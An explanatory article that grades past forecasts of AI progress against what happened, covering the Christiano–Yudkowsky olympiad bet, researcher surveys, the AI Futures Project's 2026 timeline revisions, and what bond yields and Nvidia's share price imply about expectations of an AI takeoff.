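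Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to people's views on long-term risks. The long-range forecasts were inconsistent with each other. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100.

### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet by publishing their probabilities that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad of 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 could win a gold medal in it under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth.

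In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It solved the first five of the six problems. Yudkowsky therefore won the main bet, but Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem was correct.

Yudkowsky thought the result at least twice as likely as Christiano did. Someone who had considered them equally good forecasters, and took their figures as exactly 16% and 8%, should now put two-thirds of their confidence in Yudkowsky. If no AI had won, the same person should have put about 52% in Christiano, because both forecasters had expected no AI to win.

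The result is weaker evidence about their theories of takeoff. Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but progress can be fast without being sudden. Google DeepMind's systems had already reached a silver-medal score in 2024, one point short of gold, although they took much longer than the contest allows. Christiano's theory predicts intermediate steps like this. The gold medal had little immediate effect on the economy, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but success in a contest for schoolchildren is not the kind of precursor that Christiano thought would be very profitable.

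### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2022 the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In 2023 the date was 2047, which cut the time remaining until that date from 38 years to 24. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the same two surveys.

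ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two surveys, so a large change in researchers' forecasts was reasonable. But the change also suggests that researchers had not expected such systems so soon. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasting sites and models based on computing power had also moved towards earlier dates.

The latest survey round, in December 2024, asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an important open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

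This is the largest error in any of these forecasts, but surveys ask about many milestones and people notice the ones that arrive early. If researchers expected AI to do something by 2030 and it takes until 2045, nobody can count that as an error yet.

### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its forecasters have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029.

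In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He meant an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only small changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

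The forecasts changed much more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such an AI would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters also put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

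The forecasters' main evidence was METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate a new date. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated both gave the second half of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

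That last method treats METR's estimate as correct, but a surprising measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speedup this large, and a study would report one half the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After such a report, the forecaster's probability should rise to 17%, not 100%. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, but at least two of their simpler methods also relied on data from Anthropic.

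METR also only guessed at AI's share of the speedup, and 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the public report omits the evidence for ruling out training compute as the cause. The revision could therefore be an overreaction, although most earlier errors by AI forecasters were in the opposite direction.

In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reports on the new forecasts and on the evidence that AI is speeding up research. Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. If both groups were responding to METR's study, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

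### Interest rates as a forecast

Hanson had expected investors to anticipate a transformation by AI. If they do, the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, should rise years beforehand. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. Economists often write this as

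r = ρ + θg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 1% and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 2%. If growth rises to 11%, the rate rises to 12%.

In January 2023, when long-term real interest rates were below 2%, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this argument to conclude that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Bond investors have a lot of money at stake, so the low rates are good evidence that they were not confident of a takeoff soon.

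It is much weaker evidence that they considered one unlikely. Suppose a 30-year bond would pay a real 2% a year in a world without a takeoff, and that a takeoff in ten years would raise short-term rates to 12% for the remaining twenty. The bond's price is the average of what it would be worth in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

| Chance of a takeoff in ten years | Yearly yield on the bond |
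|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 8.7% |

A 10% chance adds only 0.3 percentage points, which other news could easily hide. For example, the real yield on ten-year American government bonds rose from about −1% at the start of 2022 to more than 2% in the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT came out during that time, but the yield rose mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

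Investors who expect a takeoff may also not bet on it. Someone who bets that rates will rise has to wait until other investors agree, which might take a decade, and the winnings are worthless if AI kills everyone. Bond prices may therefore not reflect what the best-informed people believe.

### What Nvidia's share price implies

Nvidia's share price seems more promising, because nearly all the company's revenue comes from GPUs and the price reflects the profits investors expect. In 2025, a blogger estimated future GPU sales from analysts' forecast that Nvidia would sell $250 billion worth of products in 2027. If 92% of that came from GPUs at $18,000 each, and Nvidia had 80% of the market, the world would buy about 16 million GPUs that year.

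Beyond the analysts' forecasts, the range became enormous. The share price was consistent with production of anything from 15 million to 250 million GPUs in 2030, and from 30 million to 30 billion in 2035. Two invented futures show why:

| | Nvidia stays dominant | GPUs become a commodity |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs sold worldwide in a year | 5 million | 100 million |
| Nvidia's share of them | 90% | 20% |
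| Price of a GPU | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia's profit margin | 55% | 20% |
| Nvidia's yearly profit | $99 billion | $100 billion |

Investors would value Nvidia about equally in these two cases, although the second has 20 times as many chips at a much lower price. A rising share price therefore shows that investors expect more profit from AI hardware, but it doesn't show that they expect the hardware to become scarce or expensive.

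One forecast about share prices was wrong. In 2021 Christiano expected Nvidia to do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia was worth about half a trillion dollars at the time and passed $4 trillion in July 2025, growing far faster than Microsoft, Google or TSMC. He had expected demand for computing to grow, but had not expected one company to keep so much of the profit.

### Which parts people could foresee

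The forecasts use different units, so the easiest way to compare them is to ask how early or late each one was.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | Above 50% by June 2025 (Hypermind, 2021) | Three years early |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 97% in 2030 (Todd, 2025) | 94% by September 2026, more than three years early |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million by the end of 2024 (superforecasters, 2022) | Higher by 2023 |
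| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 (Cotra, 2020) | Still hundreds of millions in July 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026, about five months early |
| Rent on an H100 in 2026 | Lower than in 2025 (most market observers) | Higher |

Revenue looks the most predictable, but people forecast it much closer to the event. Todd also found errors in both directions. *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading developers by the end of the year may be too high.

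Todd thinks he underestimated capability partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also forgot that a test score rising from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one rising from 10% to 20%. Either mistake would make steady exponential progress look surprisingly fast.

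Many forecasters did better on the economy, correctly expecting little effect on national output or employment by 2026. Someone could therefore have foreseen both rapid progress and a mostly normal economy. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly this combination for the years before a takeoff, as had people who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy.

The superforecasters' spending forecasts were far too low. According to Hadshar, many tournament participants started from current costs and added a modest increase. For the years after 2024, the superforecasters' median forecasts implied that the cost of the largest run would double every 8.4 years, when it had been doubling about every eight months. Cotra's forecasts were too high. *Who’s right about inputs to the biological anchors model* notes that she expected the largest run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million a year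 later, whereas GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million.

The superforecasters and Cotra both underestimated how cheap computing would get. Hadshar found that a dollar already bought more computing in 2023 than the superforecasters had expected for 2024 or Cotra for 2025. These errors make it harder to credit anyone with predicting the 2026 rise in rents. To predict the whole course of prices, a forecaster in 2022 would have had to expect computing to get cheaper even faster than most people thought, and then expect old chips to become more expensive to rent.

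### Forecasts that came too early

Several bold forecasts were also wrong. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades well-known predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only the one about the olympiad gold medal as correct. The other four predicted progress too soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code.

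Some of these forecasts missed by much more than others. Hospitals still need radiologists a decade after Hinton's forecast, but coding agents became dependable for many programmers within months of the date Amodei gave. Todd suggests that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, it usually takes six to eighteen. The website also selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be too bold.

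A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, mentioned in a review of Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy published, found weak signs that the crowd had expected progress to come too fast. A forecaster relying only on that record might reasonably have predicted slower progress just before AI began to advance faster than forecast.

People remember successful predictions more often than failed ones. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who predicted AI's recent success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one success doesn't show how good his other forecasts are. If 1,000 people each picked a year at random between 2025 and 2044 for the first olympiad gold medal, about 50 would be right.
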